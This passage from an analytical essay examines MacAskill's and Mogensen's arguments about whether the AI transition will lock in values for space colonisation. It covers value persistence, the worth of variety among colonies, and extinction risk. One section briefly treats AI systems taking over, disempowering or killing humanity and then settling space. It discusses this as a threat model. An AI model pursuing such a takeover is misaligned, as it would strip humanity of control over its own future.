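Mogensen objects that MacAskill's version of the hinge hypothesis differs from Parfit's. MacAskill asks whether we are among the most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live, which can be true only if humanity survives, whereas Parfit worried that it might not. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, lowering the risk of extinction this century would not be urgent.

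The difference has a large effect on the odds. MacAskill argues that, before looking at any evidence, people should treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who will live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Mogensen replies that we don't know how many are to come, and that the possibility of a short future can dominate the calculation. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that possibility alone contributes

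10% × 1 million / 7.7 billion = 1 in 77,000,

which is more than ten trillion times as high.

A low starting probability is therefore a weak objection to Parfit, who allowed for a short future. It is a stronger objection to the claim that people alive now will set the values of a galaxy for billions of years, because that claim assumes a long and probably crowded future. The arguments for lock-in have to be strong enough to overcome that low starting probability.

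### What the transition decides

If one government controls every launch and its colonies keep their values, the AI transition almost entirely determines which values govern space. It decides which government that is and may also decide the government's goals. Later people can decide whatever the constitution leaves open, which could include most of what they care about from day to day, but they can overrule the founders only if the founders gave them a way to.

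Even then, people who died long before the AI transition may deserve part of the credit or blame. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill considers it possible that the United States will win the race to superintelligence and build AGI-enforced institutions on the liberal ideas in its constitution. In that case, the Founding Fathers would have steered the long-term future from the eighteenth century, and the transition would have made their influence permanent.

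When several groups launch and all keep their values, the transition also decides how many stars each group gets. After that, the groups can trade, give stars away and, if attack is easy enough, conquer each other. Improving one group's values does less good in this case than it would if that group had no rivals. If a group with 40% of the stars becomes 10 percentage points more likely to have good values, the expected share of stars governed by good values rises by only 4 points. Moving a tenth of all the stars from a group with a 30% chance of good values to one with a 70% chance also adds 4 points, so a negotiator who cares about the far future should work on the shares as well as the values.

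If values are unstable, the founders lose most of this power. The AI transition still decides whether there are any colonies and what values they start with, and it may decide whether they ever have a common authority. After that, each colony's residents have the most say over their own star and little over anyone else's. A colony's values might also stabilize later, for example if its residents use AI to lock them in 50,000 years after arriving. That would be the colony's decisive moment, and other colonies could reach theirs at different times.

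Strong selection at the frontier also limits later people. Colonists there can adopt slower ways of living only by falling behind, and then they no longer determine what the frontier is like. People behind the frontier are freer, though they may inherit stars that faster colonists have already burned. No set of values chosen at the start would survive a race, but the founders may be able to prevent one. A government that controls every launch could do this, and so could rivals who agree on enforceable rules before they leave. If Hanson is right that nobody could stop a race later, the period before colonists leave could be extremely important.

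### How much of a good start survives

Suppose that some action now raises the chance that colonies start with good values from 50% to 60%. Let *s* be the share of colonies that still have their founding values at some later date. Colonies that have changed have good values with probability *b*, whatever they started with. If the chance of good founding values is *p*, the chance that a randomly chosen colony has good values at the later date is

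*sp* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

Raising *p* by 10 percentage points therefore raises the total by 10*s* points. If every colony keeps its founding values, the lasting gain is 10 points. If the risk of change is 1% every thousand years, 37% of colonies still have their founding values after 100,000 years, and the gain is 3.7 points. After a million years, it is 0.0004 points.

A gain that fades can still be large while it lasts. At that rate, a colony keeps its founding values for about 100,000 years on average. Across a thousand colonies, 10 extra percentage points for 100,000 years are equivalent to about 10 million extra years of good values in one star system. By comparison, our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years. Someone who cares about the total amount of good would value this gain highly, although it is a tiny fraction of what a billion years of stable values would give.

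The assumption that colonies keep nothing of their old values when they change is also rather strong. A colony that abandons a humane constitution might replace it with one that is nearly as humane. If each change preserves nine-tenths of the advantage from a good start, and the risk of change is 1% every thousand years, the advantage shrinks by an average of only 0.1% every thousand years. After a million years 37% is left, so the gain is again 3.7 points, even though almost every colony has changed its values several times. Whether founding values matter therefore depends on what colonies change into as well as how often they change.

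In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says that a society has some chance of never leaving its current state only if its risk of leaving falls fast enough for the total over all future time to be finite. This means the risk must fall faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is time. A colony with a 1% risk of changing in each period, where each period is twice as long as the last, may stay the same for a billion years but will eventually change, because its total risk is infinite. If the risk also halves each period, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, the total is about 2%, and about 98% of such colonies never change. Founders who wanted to improve the very long run might therefore do best to focus on the colonies' early years.

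### Whether variety is worth anything in itself

More variety among colonies does not make them better on average. If a single government sets the values of a hundred star systems, and there is a 50% chance that its values are good, the expected share of good systems is 50%. The expected share is the same if each system chooses independently with a 50% chance of choosing good values.

The results are much less predictable under the single government. Either every system is good or none is, so the standard deviation of the good share, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is 50 percentage points. For a hundred independent systems it is

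√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The good share will almost certainly be between 35% and 65%.

Someone who counts every good system equally has no reason to prefer either arrangement. People who think each additional good system adds less value than the one before should prefer independence. Suppose they value an outcome by the square root of the share of stars that turn out good, so that going from none to a quarter is as big an improvement as going from a quarter to all of them. For them, the single government is worth as much as a guarantee that 25% of the stars turn out good, and the hundred independent systems are worth as much as a guarantee of almost 50%.

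MacAskill has some sympathy for this view. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)* (2022), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he said he would intuitively refuse to give up one perfectly blissful galaxy for a 50% chance that all 20 billion accessible galaxies flourish. He also thought it would be hard to defend that refusal with a theory, because the theory would have to imply that further good galaxies add very little value.

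Some goals depend on extreme results rather than on the average. A hundred independent systems, each with a 50% chance of being good, are nearly certain to include at least one good one. That is enough for someone who needs only one, perhaps to preserve art or to show the others what is possible. But the chance that all hundred are good is about one in 10³⁰, so someone who wants every system to be good would do better with a single government, which has a 50% chance of achieving that.

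People who most want to avoid having even one very bad system have a similar reason to fear independence. Suppose the single government has a 1% chance of very bad values, such as a liking for torture, and so does each independent system. The chance of at least one very bad system is then 1% under the single government and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, with a hundred independent systems. But if the single government is very bad, all hundred systems suffer, so the expected number of very bad systems is one in both cases. Someone who wants to minimize total suffering should therefore be indifferent, and someone who mainly fears suffering on a vast scale should prefer independence.

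Giving suffering extra weight doesn't change this. In draft work he mentions in *Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that bad things should count for roughly four to ten times as much as good ones. That could affect whether launching probes is a good idea at all, but one very bad system out of a hundred would still do equal harm, on average, under either arrangement. The series concentrates on improving futures that are already good. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, co-author Fin Moorhouse explains that they left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore.

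The independent systems may also be less independent than they look, since they all come from the same planet. If the correlation between any two of them is just 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always match, the standard deviation rises from 5 points to about 16.5. With a million such systems, it would still be near 16. Founders who want variety as insurance would do better to send people with different ideas than more copies of the same colony.

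The same 50% chance of being good may not apply to a single government. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that the kind of person who becomes a global dictator is more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictatorship would also lose the benefits of trade between people with different moral views. On the other hand, independent groups might start a race that favors Locusts. These differences could change the expected share of good systems, which matters to everyone, whether or not they value variety.

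### Why extinction and takeover come first

All these calculations assume that somebody reaches the stars. Suppose that civilization has an 80% chance of surviving long enough to launch, and that founding values and the values that later replace them each have a 50% chance of being good. The table compares two ways of improving the expected share of good colonies.

| Colonies that keep their founding values | Gain from raising the chance of good founding values from 50% to 60% | Gain from raising the chance of survival from 80% to 90% |
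|---|---|---|
| All | 8 points | 5 points |
| 37% | 3 points | 5 points |
| 0.004% | practically none | 5 points |

The gain from survival stays the same because extinction leaves no colonies that could later change for the better, whether one group or several would have launched. With strong selection, the gain depends on the kind of colonies competition produces. If one frontier colony in ten is good, the gain falls to 1 point, and if most are worse than empty space, survival could do harm. But extinction would still decide the outcome, because no humans would be left to race or to prevent the race.

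If humans died out, another civilization might eventually take their place. In 2022, MacAskill said on Conversations with Tyler that this was unlikely. By 2025 he thought there was a better than even chance that another species on Earth would build a civilization, provided most other mammals survived. If no other species did so, he thought there was about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Together, these estimates leave about a 25% chance that it stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as our own descendants, preventing extinction is worth about a quarter as much as it first appears, or 1.25 points instead of 5 in the table.

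If AI systems took over before launch, they would probably settle space themselves. MacAskill expects AI systems that had disempowered or killed humanity to go on building a civilization. If they also wanted other stars, they would send the probes. They might act as a single launcher or divide the stars among themselves, and their colonies' values might change or compete at the frontier. In every case, the takeover would have determined who settled space, and there would be no human colonies whose values could later recover.

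Calling a takeover bad for the very long run, however, assumes that the AI civilization would be worse than a human one. MacAskill points out that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can predict how good a future civilization will be. Someone who is confident in that comparison should at least consider whether it also matters if the United States or China becomes dominant. Strong selection makes the assumption harder to defend, because the frontier might end up much the same whoever launched. The takeover would still decide what happened to everyone on Earth, which is reason enough to prevent it.

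MacAskill thinks that improving the futures in which humanity survives may be at least as important as ensuring survival. In *Better Futures* he puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating all risk to survival would gain 2% of the best feasible future's value (20% × 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%). He admits that the second task is probably harder to make progress on.

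The comparison also depends on whether improvements last. If colonies that change go back to achieving 10% of what they could, the 72% is multiplied by the share of colonies that keep their founding values. The result stays above 2% as long as that share is above about 3%, so moderately stable values are enough for his argument. But at a 1% risk of change every thousand years, the share falls below 3% after about 350,000 years.

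### How much this century might settle

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill gives a rough estimate that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance here measures how widely the possible futures differ in value. He expects most of the reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, such as concentrated power, AGI-enforced institutions and the settlement of space.

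MacAskill's estimate that this century will reduce the expected variance by a third is a personal judgement, not the output of a model. People with quite different beliefs could arrive at the same figure. One person might think there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. Another might be certain that it will rule out some of the best and worst futures and leave the rest open. If the variance does fall by exactly a third, the standard deviation falls by only about 18%. A one-third reduction would be a very large effect for one century in a future that could last billions of years, but it would still leave most of the uncertainty in 2100 for later people to resolve.

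William MacAskill used to be much more skeptical. His 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* defined the hinge hypothesis as the claim that we are living at the most influential time ever. In the chapter that grew out of it, he calculated that raising a claim's probability from one in 100 million to one in ten would take evidence ten million times more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. For evidence from a good medical trial, that figure might be three, and the case for a decisive AI transition rested on informal arguments. He also expected later generations to know more about science and morality, and therefore to spend money better.

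He already took seriously one argument that the present is unusual. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow, and people alive now are living through a short period of very fast change. He told Cowen in 2022 that this made it at least plausible that we live at a very influential time, though not that we live at the most influential one.

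By 2025 he had changed his view, and his research with it. He told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had informally compared people who reason from long-run averages with people who reason from the details of a particular trend, and found that the second group kept being right. His examples were the early spread of the coronavirus, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once.

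He wishes he had recorded his predictions more formally, and he acknowledges that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, don't share many of his views. None of the successes he lists concerned how long anyone's values last, so they are better evidence that AGI could arrive soon than that its effects would last a million years across star systems.
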